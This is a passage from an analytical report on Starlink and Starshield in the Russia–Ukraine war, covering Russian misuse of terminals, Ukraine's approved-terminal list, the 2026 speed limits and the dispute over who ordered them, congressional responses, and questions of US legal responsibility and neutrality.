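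As a paying customer, Poland had a better claim to uninterrupted service than Ukraine had in the first months of the war. But it did not control the network, and a lawsuit would take far longer than SpaceX needs to disable a terminal. Polish politics also put the service at risk. In August 2025 Poland's president vetoed a bill on support for Ukrainian refugees that also covered the Starlink payments, and the government warned that the payments would stop. A replacement law the next month kept them going.

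### How Russia came to use Starlink

*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023 at the latest, and widely by 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported that they got around SpaceX's attempts to block them by account and by location by buying terminals through third countries and on the black market. Blocking by location does not work against a Russian drone flying over Ukraine, because Ukraine's own army needs coverage there.

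Russia began guiding drones through Starlink on a large scale in December 2025, as Ukraine had been doing for years. A pilot using an ordinary radio link loses contact with a drone that flies too far or too low, and a jammer near the target can drown out the signal. A satellite link lets the pilot watch live video from hundreds of kilometres away and is much harder to jam from the ground.

Meduza (2026) reported that a Russian unit called Rubikon used the new drones to hit moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, the main supply route for Ukrainian forces in western Donbas. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* also found that Starlink had extended the range of Russia's smaller attack drones. In February, Meduza (2026) reported that other drones had targeted aircraft on the ground, though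 one hit a mock F-16.

According to Khimich, a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026. The next day three drones, reportedly also equipped with Starlink, hit a passenger train carrying 291 people in the Kharkiv region, killing six (Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia’s drones deadlier—and harder to jam* (2026)).

### Speed limits, then a list

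Mykhailo Fedorov, who had asked Musk for Starlink in 2022, had just become Ukraine's defence minister. On 29 January he said his team had contacted SpaceX. Within about two days the company had imposed a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, puts the limit at 75 kilometres an hour, and Meduza reported 90 in February. Either limit would disconnect a Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses most, because it flies at roughly twice that speed.

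A speed limit is hard to evade because the network measures each terminal's speed itself, but the limit applies to Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called it a temporary emergency measure that a better solution would replace (Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*).

That solution was the approved-terminal list, which Ukrainians call the "white list". Ukraine's cabinet created it by resolution, and its rules took effect on 2 February. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX enforces it by refusing service in Ukraine to any terminal whose identifiers are not on it. Fedorov called this the only technical solution, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*.

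Civilians register at post offices and government service centres. According to Hromadske's *Ukraine to create Starlink ‘white list’ via ASCs, Diia and DELTA system*, businesses use Diia, the state's online portal, and soldiers use DELTA, a secure military system. Interfax-Ukraine reported that a unit only has to submit the terminal's number and does not have to take ownership of the terminal or hand over the account details. This makes registration easier for an army that received many of its terminals from volunteers and donors. The ministry sent SpaceX the first approvals in batches and planned to send later ones in real time.

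SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research centre. Communications between Russian units got worse. Beskrestnov said the cutoff caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, but he was not a neutral judge because he was responsible for the issue at the ministry.

Approval did not necessarily allow a terminal to work while moving fast. Guidance from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reported in *Starlink registration*, said approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. However, another ministry notice, *How to complete Starlink verification*, said the first batch was working without restrictions. Meduza reported in October that Ukrainian military terminals could keep working because they had access to Starshield's protocols. This exemption protected Ukraine's fast drones from a measure aimed at Russia's,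 but it also made them dependent on Starshield, whose limits are set by the US government, according to Musk. A new speed limit affected Starshield in October 2026.

The list further weakens the claim, made to the ITU in the Iranian case, that SpaceX could not practically police every terminal. Within about a week of being asked, SpaceX started checking every terminal in Ukraine, a large country, against a government list. Iran's list would be even simpler to enforce, because Iran has approved no terminals.

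### Agents and borrowed names

Russia responded by getting its terminals onto the list. In late July 2026 Ukraine's security service, the SSU, announced the arrest of a man in Dnipro who had allegedly registered more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces. According to the SSU, Russian intelligence found him through online offers of easy money. He registered the first terminal in his own name, then activated others at post offices using other people's personal data. The SSU blocked all the terminals after identifying him.

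In another case, according to the SSU, agents registered 76 terminals using forged passports and the help of a postal worker. In August the SSU detained a man accused of registering 27 terminals in Izium, a city near the front (Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026)). In November investigators uncovered a scheme involving more than 160 terminals, some registered in children's names, according to Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ* (2026, in Ukrainian).

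These four cases involve more than 1,260 terminals. That total relies on accusations by an agency that likes to publicize its arrests, but it also excludes any schemes the agency has not found. Khimich concludes that a network open to civilians cannot reliably keep an enemy out, so a government has to restrict civilian use or accept some abuse. That seems right, but it understates how much the list helped. Before February, Russia needed only a terminal and a foreign account. Afterwards it also needed a Ukrainian identity and usually a collaborator, and one arrest could lead to a thousand terminals being disabled.

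### A request to use Starlink over Russia

The list governed terminals inside Ukraine. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry also wanted to use Starlink over Russian territory, where Ukraine was attacking targets such as oil refineries. President Volodymyr Zelensky described the request to journalists on 22 August, as reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

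Zelensky understood that SpaceX had agreed and that only political approval was missing, so he raised the request with Trump. They agreed that the US government would discuss it internally if SpaceX was ready to proceed. The plan would have cost more than $1 billion, and Zelensky took it to the leaders of the European Commission and the European Council. When he next met Trump, Trump told him that Musk had refused, and accused Zelensky of deceiving him. Zelensky later heard that Musk considered the plan a major escalation.

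This is one side's account, and Zelensky heard Musk's reasons second-hand. SpaceX's staff may have agreed before Musk overruled them, or the ministry may have misunderstood the company from the start. If Zelensky's account is broadly right, Ukraine needed consent from both Washington and Musk, and Musk's refusal was enough to stop the plan. Musk had said he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn Starlink on near Crimea, but nothing in Zelensky's account suggests that Trump gave such an order for Russia.

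### What Ukraine could now rely on

The contracts settled who would pay for part of the service, so Musk could no longer plausibly threaten to stop funding it, as he could in October 2022. They also gave the Pentagon a supplier it could hold to an agreement. Ukraine gained less because the Starshield contract is with Washington. If SpaceX changes a setting, Ukraine has to ask the US government to act, and the US government may have requested the change.

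The list lets Ukrainian officials, rather than SpaceX, decide which terminals belong to legitimate users and withdraw approval when they discover a fraud. Ukraine lacked this power in 2022. In effect, it has begun to authorize and supervise the users of an American satellite network, a job that American space licences had not assigned to anyone. But approval only makes a terminal eligible for service, and SpaceX keeps all its other controls.

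Neither the contracts nor the list required SpaceX or the US government to explain a restriction publicly. A commander in 2026 could be more confident than in 2022 that the service had been paid for, but no more confident that the coverage or the speed limit would stay the same from one day to the next.

### European alternatives

Ukraine could reduce its dependence on Starlink by using another network, but none is nearly as large. Starlink had more than 11,000 satellites in October 2026, according to Reuters. The French company Eutelsat runs about 650 under the name OneWeb. Germany has paid for some Ukrainian users to connect to them, but in April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive put the number of terminals in Ukraine at under a thousand, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. OneWeb's entire network can carry about 1.1 terabits of data per second. According to SpaceX's prospectus, each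 of its next-generation satellites is designed to send down one terabit per second.

The European Union is building its own network, IRIS², for secure government communications and commercial broadband. In December 2024 it signed the contract with a group led by Eutelsat, SES and Hispasat. The network is planned to have about 290 satellites and cost €10.6 billion, most of it public money. In early 2026 EU officials were aiming to start the first government services in 2029. Even if they meet that date, Ukraine's current Starshield contract will have expired about two years earlier.

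## October to December 2026: speed limits on Ukraine's terminals and the dispute over who ordered them

In early October 2026 the United States and Ukraine were in dispute over Ukraine's continuing attacks on Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices just before the midterm elections, though experts mainly blamed the war with Iran. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that the United States was frustrated with the strikes. They also defended a deal under which Russia would supply diesel to American and world markets. Zelensky called the deal "weak", and Trump called for elections in Ukraine. According to The Straits Times, American officials also privately threatened to stop sharing the intelligence that Ukraine uses to defend itself against Russian missiles. On the night of 13 to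 14 October, Ukraine's fast drones began to lose their Starshield connection.

### Ten days in October

Ukraine's forces had no warning of the limit. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer and former adviser to the defence minister, was the first to report it publicly and suggested that SpaceX had acted at the Trump administration's request. H.ua reported that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Zelensky, confirmed the limit and said it was no coincidence.

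Reports disagree about how fast a terminal could move before it lost its connection. Most put the threshold at 100 miles an hour (about 160 kilometres an hour). But an airborne assault corps fighting near Huliaipole, in the south-east, found that its drones could lose contact for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian military tests on 14 October reportedly found a limit of about 63 miles an hour (roughly 100 kilometres an hour), while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged one of 100 miles an hour. Nine US senators cited both figures in a letter reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), which dates the restrictions to between 12 and 14 October.

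SpaceX may have relaxed the limit after the first day. On 15 October a person in Ukraine's defence ministry told Reuters that terminals were working in motion again, but only at up to 160 kilometres an hour, which implies that the limit had been stricter. But h.ua had already reported the 160-kilometre threshold on the morning of 14 October, so different units may have experienced the same setting differently.

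The limit hampered interceptors and strike drones the most. Interceptors crash into Russian attack drones, so they have to fly faster than their targets, some of which now have jet engines. Strike drones hit supply lines, munitions depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres beyond the front. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that some of Ukraine's most used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. Pilots who slowed down to stay connected gave Russian gunners more time to shoot at the drones.

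Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine while the limit lasted, according to a letter from Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). That figure does not show how many more attacks succeeded because of the limit. The senators also wrote that American personnel in Kyiv had struggled to reach their shelters during air raids in the same period. The raids coincided with reported problems in intelligence sharing, whose cause is unclear, so the speed limit may have had nothing to do with that difficulty.

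On 23 October Trump said that Musk had lifted the limits. The US military and Zelensky said the limits were still in force, according to h.ua's *Пентагон відмовився розслідувати збої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026). The next day Ukraine's new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, announced that the army had regained full use of the service, with stable connections for terminals moving at more than 400 kilometres an hour (CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*).

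### The limit returns

Ukraine's terminals worked at full speed for less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky said that troops had recorded serious disruptions for several days along the entire front line and over Russian-occupied Ukraine. The speed limit was again 161 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026).

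This time SpaceX denied any restriction. *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told the news site Axios it had made no change. SpaceX told Ukraine that any problem was technical, and Zelensky said he did not believe it. When a reporter asked Trump on 16 November about the new limits, he answered, "I haven't heard that" (Heins, *'I haven't heard that'*, 2026).

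By late November the limit applied only over occupied territory. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) quotes a senior member of Ukraine's military who said this was clearly "a political decision". A second military source said the limit had badly affected medium-range strike drones such as the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kilograms of explosives and fly up to 700 kilometres. Some missions had lost very large numbers of drones, and commanders had cancelled others.

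Zelensky confirmed that Starshield was working normally over land Ukraine held. But in remarks summarized in h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026), he said the remaining limit still weakened the defence of that land. Interceptors had trouble catching jet-powered Shaheds over occupied territory. Once the Shaheds crossed the front, Ukraine often shot them down too late to protect power stations and other infrastructure.

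Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia, and the new limit partly extended that ban to occupied Ukraine. Zelensky objected that anyone extending the ban this way was partly recognizing the territories as "not ours" (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*).

The restricted area stopped at the edge of Russian-held territory, which is evidence against a technical fault, because an ordinary breakdown would not follow that line. SpaceX might have applied its rule for Russia to occupied Ukraine by accident, much as Sinicyn thought an outdated map had caused the outages of 2022. But the limit was still there two weeks after Ukraine's president complained about it in public, so even if it began as a mistake, somebody had probably chosen by then to keep it.

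### Who gave the order?

Most of the competing explanations concern the October limit. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026), an Associated Press report, described "a blame game of sorts" among Trump's officials and their allies.

The officials who told Reuters about a White House order said Pentagon leaders received it as a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. They did not say who carried out the order. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had phoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon for an explanation and had learned that the White House had made the decision. This supports the officials' account, though the Americans who spoke to Kyiv may have had the same information as those who spoke to Reuters, or been the same people.

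On 20 October CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported, also citing anonymous sources, that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions. At about the same time, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions unilaterally under its terms of service, and Rubio said that decisions about access to Starlink rested with the company. Shaheen and Coons later cited both statements alongside Musk's claim that the US military and ultimately the president made such decisions.

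Musk gave a different explanation around the time the service recovered. He said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that allowed lethal Ukrainian drone strikes, according to Carter (2026) in *Musk*. He accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for attacks. An adviser to Zelensky called the remarks "very strange".

The table compares each account with the claim that somebody in the White House asked for the limit.

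| Account of the October limit | Who gave it | Could it be true if the White House asked for the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The president made no such request | A senior US official | Yes, if another official made it |
| It was a "technical malfunction" | The White House | Only if a fault occurred as well as the order |
| The US military or the president decides Starshield limits | Musk | Yes |
| Musk made the decision | CBS's unnamed sources | Yes, if he agreed to a request or suggested it |
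| SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service | Hegseth | Yes, because having the power does not mean SpaceX acted alone |
| Decisions about Starlink access rest with SpaceX | Rubio | Yes, if SpaceX was free to refuse, or if he meant only civilian Starlink |
| SpaceX closed a loophole in civilian Starlink | Musk | Yes, because that is a different service |

The simplest explanation that fits most of the evidence is that a White House official other than Trump asked for the limit, the Pentagon passed on the request, and Musk approved it. Reuters and CBS would then both be right, and the senior official's denial would be accurate but misleading. The White House's silence about its other officials also supports this explanation, because if none of them had asked for the limit, it could easily have said so.

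Musk may also have wanted the limit. He had worried about escalation since 2022 and, by Zelensky's account, had refused months earlier to let Ukraine use Starlink over Russia. He could have proposed the limit to someone in the White House, then carried it out when the message came back through the Pentagon. CBS's wording, that his decision "led to" the restrictions, fits this explanation and simple compliance equally well.

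Musk's and Hegseth's accounts contradict each other. Musk said only the government could set limits on Starshield, while Hegseth suggested that SpaceX had done so unilaterally under its terms of service. At least one of them was wrong about who had that power, and each gave an account that suited him. The unpublished contract would probably show who had it.

A malfunction is the least convincing explanation for what happened in October. It could account for part of it, for instance if engineers trying to set a limit of 160 kilometres an hour at first cut terminals off at 100. But it does not explain why only Starshield slowed down, or why three officials would describe an order that nobody had given.

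It is also unclear which limit Musk meant when he referred to a loophole. EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026) links to another EconoTimes report, which distinguishes Musk's allegation about commercial Starlink from Zelensky's defense of Starshield. If Musk meant only commercial Starlink, his remark does not explain the Starshield limit. If he meant the October limit, he was saying that SpaceX had imposed it, ten days after he said such decisions belonged to the government.

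A White House order is therefore likely but unproven, since all the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. There is even less evidence about who ordered the November limit. In October Zelensky had called the restriction a US government decision, but on 27 November he said that it was technically SpaceX's doing and that he did not know who had made the political decision. He also reported "positive signals" from the Americans about lifting the limit.

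### The inspector general declines

On 15 October, within two days of the first limit, four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to investigate. The group, led by Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis, wanted to know whether US officials had directed the change, approved it or known of it beforehand, and whether SpaceX had acted independently. The senators noted that the US Space Force administered at least some of the contracts, and that Ukraine's previous arrangement had set no speed limit.

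Moring first suggested that the senators take their questions to the Pentagon's policy office. That office told Moring that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, and Moring gave the senators the same answer on 27 October. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the inspector general's office might reconsider its decision not to investigate if new information emerged. Shaheen called the decision "concerning" and asked for a full investigation.

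The contract should show whether SpaceX had the right to change the service. But the senators had also asked whether an American official had told SpaceX to change it, and the people who manage the contract may not know what the White House said to the Pentagon's leaders. If Reuters' sources were right, the Pentagon had received the order, and the inspector general was leaving it to the Pentagon to examine its own role.

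### Letters to Musk and the White House

By 21 October four senators were seeking records from SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026). Two days later House members from Silicon Valley wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, demanding a government-wide investigation. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they argued that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or Trump had restricted an ally's military communications. They also warned that foreign customers would conclude that American technology was unreliable or open to political interference. They did not mention that another official might have given the order, the possibility that best fits the published accounts.

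The most detailed request came from Shaheen and Coons, who wrote to Musk on 13 November, the day after Ukraine reported the second limit. They asked SpaceX to preserve its contracts, network logs, configuration changes and communications with the White House and the Pentagon since 1 September, including messages on personal phones and encrypted apps. They also asked it to say by 30 November who had authorized each restriction, when it took effect, and whether anyone outside SpaceX had directed it.

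These are the right records to ask for. Logs could show when an engineer changed the speed setting, and messages from the days before could show who wanted it changed. If SpaceX made no change in November, as it told Axios, its logs should support that. But Shaheen and Coons were in the Senate minority and could not force SpaceX to hand anything over.

### The threat to SpaceX's funding

Jim Himes, a Democrat due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, had more leverage. In a letter to Musk on 20 November, Himes (2026) wrote that committee staff had repeatedly asked SpaceX for a briefing and received no substantive response. He argued that the government had bought Starshield under a contract, and that SpaceX had no right to alter the service just because it ran over the company's commercial satellites. He also asked which parts of Ukraine currently had service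 and whether SpaceX was making the decisions on its own initiative.

Himes wrote that without satisfactory answers, it would be difficult to keep supporting funding for the government-owned systems SpaceX was developing. A classified message to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, contained a similar warning. *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) made the threat public after CNN obtained an excerpt.

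Congress could carry out the threat through the annual intelligence authorization law, which can hold back money for a project until the agency or company meets stated conditions. On 21 November, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Congress had imposed no such restriction and that Himes might not have the votes. Withholding the money would delay satellites that the government is supposed to own and control, while leaving Ukraine dependent on the commercial network that SpaceX owns. American forces and spy agencies also rely on SpaceX too heavily to replace it quickly. How the military became so dependent may also be investigated, according to *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026).

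The 30 November deadline passed without settling the matter. *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 6 December lawmakers were still trying to establish whether SpaceX had acted independently or at the administration's direction. In a CBS interview broadcast that day, Republican representatives Brian Fitzpatrick and Mike Turner questioned whether the military should depend so heavily on one private company. One raised the possibility of the Pentagon developing its own satellite communications system. The other wanted Musk and Hegseth questioned together, which would make it harder for each to attribute the decision to the other.

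## Whether the United States is responsible in law for Starlink's decisions

Even if investigators found out exactly who slowed Ukraine's drones in October 2026, Ukraine would still need a legal case against the United States. *Legal challenges of attributing malicious cyber activities against space activities* explains that a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Lawyers writing about Starlink have argued mostly about attribution, but Ukraine would have more trouble finding an obligation that the United States had breached.

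### Is serving a customer an activity in outer space?

Article VI applies to "national activities in outer space". SpaceX's activities are clearly national, because it is an American company with American licences. It is less clear that decisions about who may use Starlink are activities in outer space, because employees make them in an office and customers use the network on the ground.

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, considered a similar problem in *The Eye in Space* (Articles of War, 2022), after the Finnish company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images from its satellites. Nasu accepts that operating the satellites is a Finnish space activity, but argues that space law does not govern what people on the ground do with data or radio signals from a satellite. On that view, Article VI does not cover a Ukrainian drone attack guided through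 Starlink, though it might cover SpaceX's decision to connect the drone.

It makes sense to treat decisions about where and for whom the network works as part of operating it, and therefore as space activities, whether they are carried out by the satellites or by computers on the ground. SpaceX could cut off an area by stopping its satellites from exchanging signals with it, which is a change partly in space, or by blocking the accounts of everyone there, which can leave the satellites working as before. The soldiers lose their connection either way, and it would be odd for American responsibility to depend on which method an engineer chose. The customer's use of the connection is a separate matter.

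The United States could reply that national space laws usually use "operation" to mean navigating the satellite, as Grünfeld found. It could add that in Crimea SpaceX merely declined to extend its service. The second point is weaker because international law treats omissions as conduct, and maintaining a coverage boundary is part of running a network.

### Does Article VI make the decision American?

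If these decisions are space activities, then under the traditional reading of Article VI they all count as acts of the United States, whether or not the government knew about them. Under the rival reading, the United States is responsible for a decision only if the ordinary rules of state responsibility attribute it to the government, though the United States must still authorize and supervise the company.

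Just Security's *The Outer Space Treaty and Promoting Responsible Use of Space* goes further than either reading allows. It describes liability under Article VI as "absolute" and extends it to any consequence of a national space activity. This confuses responsibility with liability. The United States would owe compensation without proof of fault if a Starlink satellite fell on a Russian house, but not if Ukraine destroyed a Russian tank with a drone steered through Starlink.

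*When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026), which concerns satellite images, is more cautious. It argues that Article VI does not make every commercial product attributable to a state, but that private ownership alone does not rule out attribution. Villanueva would examine how the state licenses, supervises and works with the company. This is a sensible way to investigate a case, but if those ties decide attribution, Article VI adds little to the ordinary rules. Its traditional defenders would also object that the drafters meant to spare complaining states that inquiry.

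### Which rule did the United States break?

A state is not responsible for an act attributed to it unless the act also breaches an international obligation. If SpaceX doubled its prices in Poland, the traditional reading would attribute the increase to the United States. But Poland could not demand an apology or a refund from the United States, because no general rule of international law sets the price of internet access.

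International law also has no general rule obliging a state to keep supplying a country at war. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including an aid cut and a trade embargo, did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A state may end trade relations when it likes unless a treaty or other specific obligation prevents it. The embargo was unlawful only because it violated a friendship treaty between the two countries.

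Ukraine would therefore need a specific commitment. The Starshield contracts might contain one, but nobody has published them. If the service falls under a Foreign Military Sale, the contract must, under American law, let the government suspend it in unusual or compelling circumstances when the national interest requires.

Another possibility is the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, signed as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States promised in it not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to American interests. If the White House slowed Ukraine's drones to stop the strikes on Russian refineries, it would come close to breaking that promise. But the United States has described the memorandum as a political commitment, and limiting a military service may not count as economic coercion.

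Ukraine's best argument under the Outer Space Treaty would rest on Article IX's duty of due regard for other states' interests. Ukraine could say that cutting an army's communications without warning showed no such regard. The United States would answer that the duty protects other countries' own activities in space and does not entitle anyone to continued service. It could also argue that an unclear obligation should be interpreted in favour of the state's freedom to act, a principle Grünfeld applies to the treaty's vague wording.

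The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) fits the facts better. It lets a member suspend international telecommunications but requires it to notify the other members immediately. Nobody announced the October limit in advance or explained it consistently afterwards. However, the same constitution leaves members free to run military radio installations as they choose, and the United States would surely classify Starshield as one. Even if Ukraine won this argument, it would have established only a right to be notified of a suspension, which would not oblige anyone to keep providing the service.

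States also must not recognize territory seized by force as lawfully acquired. The November limit that Zelensky objected to was not recognition of that kind, although it followed the edge of Russian-held land, because it only set where Starlink would work. American sanctions on occupied Crimea may also have kept Starlink out, even though their purpose was to reject Russia's claim.

SpaceX itself had almost no obligations to Ukraine under international law, which rarely binds companies directly. Any duty to continue the service would have to come from a contract or national law.

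Iran has a much better case. The ITU's rules against unauthorized terminals bind states directly, so Iran does not need Article VI to attribute SpaceX's conduct to the United States. It could add that Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space. Iran never ratified that treaty, but it could argue that the treaty's main principles bind the United States as customary law. Grünfeld says lawyers largely accept that the principles have that status.

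### Who could complain, and where?

Ukraine is the state most affected by limits on its army's Starlink service, but it has no obvious place to bring a complaint. The Outer Space Treaty creates no court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it. The Liability Convention's claims commission deals with physical damage, not lost connections.

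The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on what Article VI means. The opinion would carry weight but would not bind the United States. International law also allows an injured state to suspend some of its own obligations towards the state that wronged it. Ukraine would take a large risk by doing this, because it would itself be in breach if it was wrong about the law, and it would be retaliating against the country whose intelligence helps it shoot down Russian missiles.

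Iran took its complaint to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which could hear it because it concerned radio. Iran could once have tried to sue the United States under their 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States had terminated that treaty before the Starlink dispute began.

Russia's complaint would be the reverse of Ukraine's, because Russia objects to the service SpaceX provides. Russia would have to rely on the law of neutrality.

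### Does a company's help draw its state into the war?

Neutrality law governs relations between states at war (belligerents) and states that stay out. A neutral state must not let a belligerent use its territory for military purposes, and must not help one side fight. The main treaty on neutrality in land war, the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, places fewer limits on private business. Article 7 does not require a neutral state to stop private exports of arms. Article 8 does not require it to stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, including equipment owned by private companies.

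Starlink fits Article 8 fairly well, because SpaceX mostly carries information that its customers produce. Villanueva doubts that the article covers companies that photograph a battlefield and label the targets, because those companies produce the militarily valuable information themselves. But SpaceX knows more about its users than a telegraph company did, and it has set speed limits because it knows what a fast-moving terminal is likely to be doing.

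Article 9 poses more of a problem for the United States. A neutral state that restricts such equipment must treat both sides alike and ensure that private owners do the same. SpaceX serves Ukraine's army and tries to block Russia's. If the United States were a traditional neutral, Russia could object to this unequal treatment under Article 9, which was written sixty years before the Outer Space Treaty, without relying on Article VI.

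But the United States does not claim to be impartial. It has armed Ukraine openly, and many Western lawyers argue that a state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war. Grünfeld notes that it is unclear whether this middle position, often called non-belligerency, is legally valid. Russia would reject it, at least when other states use it to justify helping Ukraine.

Some scholars think Article VI removes the protection that the Hague rules give private business. Gutzman goes furthest, arguing that states are responsible for everything their companies do in space, so a company serving one side in a war may make its home state a belligerent. Just Security likewise calls the danger that Starlink could make the United States a party to the war "more than theoretical".

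To reach that conclusion, a lawyer has to show that serving an army is a space activity, that Article VI makes the service an act of the United States under the law of war as well as space law, and that this act amounts to taking part in the fighting. The argument for the first claim is decent, but the arguments for the other two are much weaker.

Nasu argues that whatever Article VI means, its effect is limited to space law and does not extend to the rules on who is fighting whom. Article III requires states to follow the rest of international law in space, which a supporter of the traditional reading could cite in reply, but it does not change the conditions under which those other rules apply. Grünfeld suggests that even if Article VI would otherwise attribute private conduct to the state, a more specific rule in the Hague Convention could prevail in wartime. Under that rule, a neutral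 state is not responsible when individuals cross its border to offer their services to one side.

The claim that the United States is taking part in the war is the weakest. The US government has also sent Ukraine artillery and missiles, and on the usual legal view supplying weapons does not by itself make a state a party to a war. It would be strange if supplying internet access did, even if every Starlink connection in Ukraine were an act of the US government. Helping with a particular attack is legally riskier than general support, so guiding drones to Sevastopol would have raised a harder question than connecting a hospital or a headquarters. But to claim self-defence, Russia would still have to show an armed attack by the United States, and Nasu considers satellite data services far from sufficient to count as one.

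Ground stations could create a separate problem. Grünfeld reasons that military help from a satellite does not violate the rule on territory, because satellites are not neutral territory. Help that depends on a ground station in a neutral country might violate it, he reasons, and that would be a problem for the country hosting the station, which might not be the United States.

### Russia's threats against commercial satellites

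At a UN working group on threats to space systems, which met in Geneva from 12 to 16 September 2022, Russia argued that commercial satellites helping Ukraine are fair targets. *The Open-Ended Working Group on Space Threats* (West, 2023) records Russia as saying that such satellites were "in essence" involved in "direct participation in armed conflict", but Just Security quotes the statement as "indirect participation". The difference matters because civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in hostilities, but not when they help indirectly. Iran agreed with Russia, while the Netherlands and Germany replied that international law does not prohibit military uses of space.

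On 26 October Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, repeated the warning at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike," he said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022). TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported that he was referring to American commercial satellites in particular. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied the next day that "any attack on U.S. infrastructure will be met with a response" (*White House says US would respond if Russia targets commercial satellites*). DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022) reported that the response would be "appropriate to the threat". Another Russian diplomat, Vladimir Yermakov, later made the same threat at the UN, according to TASS's *Quasi-civilian space facilities likely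 targets for retaliatory strike*.

When Russia threatened SpaceX's satellites, the White House called them American infrastructure. In doing so it did not admit that the company's decisions were acts of the United States, since a government can protect its citizens' property without being responsible for everything they do with it.

Russia's position was less consistent. It spoke of "legitimate targets", a concept from international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought. Yet at the same Geneva meeting, according to West, it opposed applying those rules in space. They are the rules that would help Russia most, because they don't require showing that the owner's government joined the war. An object is a military target if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite advantage.

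Tara Brown, a military professor at the US Naval War College, applies that test in *Can Starlink Satellites Be Lawfully Targeted?*, published in Articles of War. Brown finds that the constellation is a valid military target because Ukraine's forces depend on it. But losing one satellite would hardly disturb the network, so it is difficult to see the definite military advantage in destroying one. This point is stronger now that Starlink has more than 11,000 working satellites, up from just over 2,000 when Brown was writing.

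Brown concludes that destroying much of the constellation would almost certainly be unlawful because, despite the advantage it would bring, it would fill low orbit with uncontrollable debris. Civilians' loss of internet access would not by itself count against the attack, but any resulting deaths or injuries would, for instance if Ukraine's air-raid warnings failed. Stanford Law School's *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) also considers that Russia could lawfully disable or destroy Starlink satellites in some circumstances, after weighing the harm to civilians. In practice, this leaves Russia with jamming and attacks on terminals in Ukraine.

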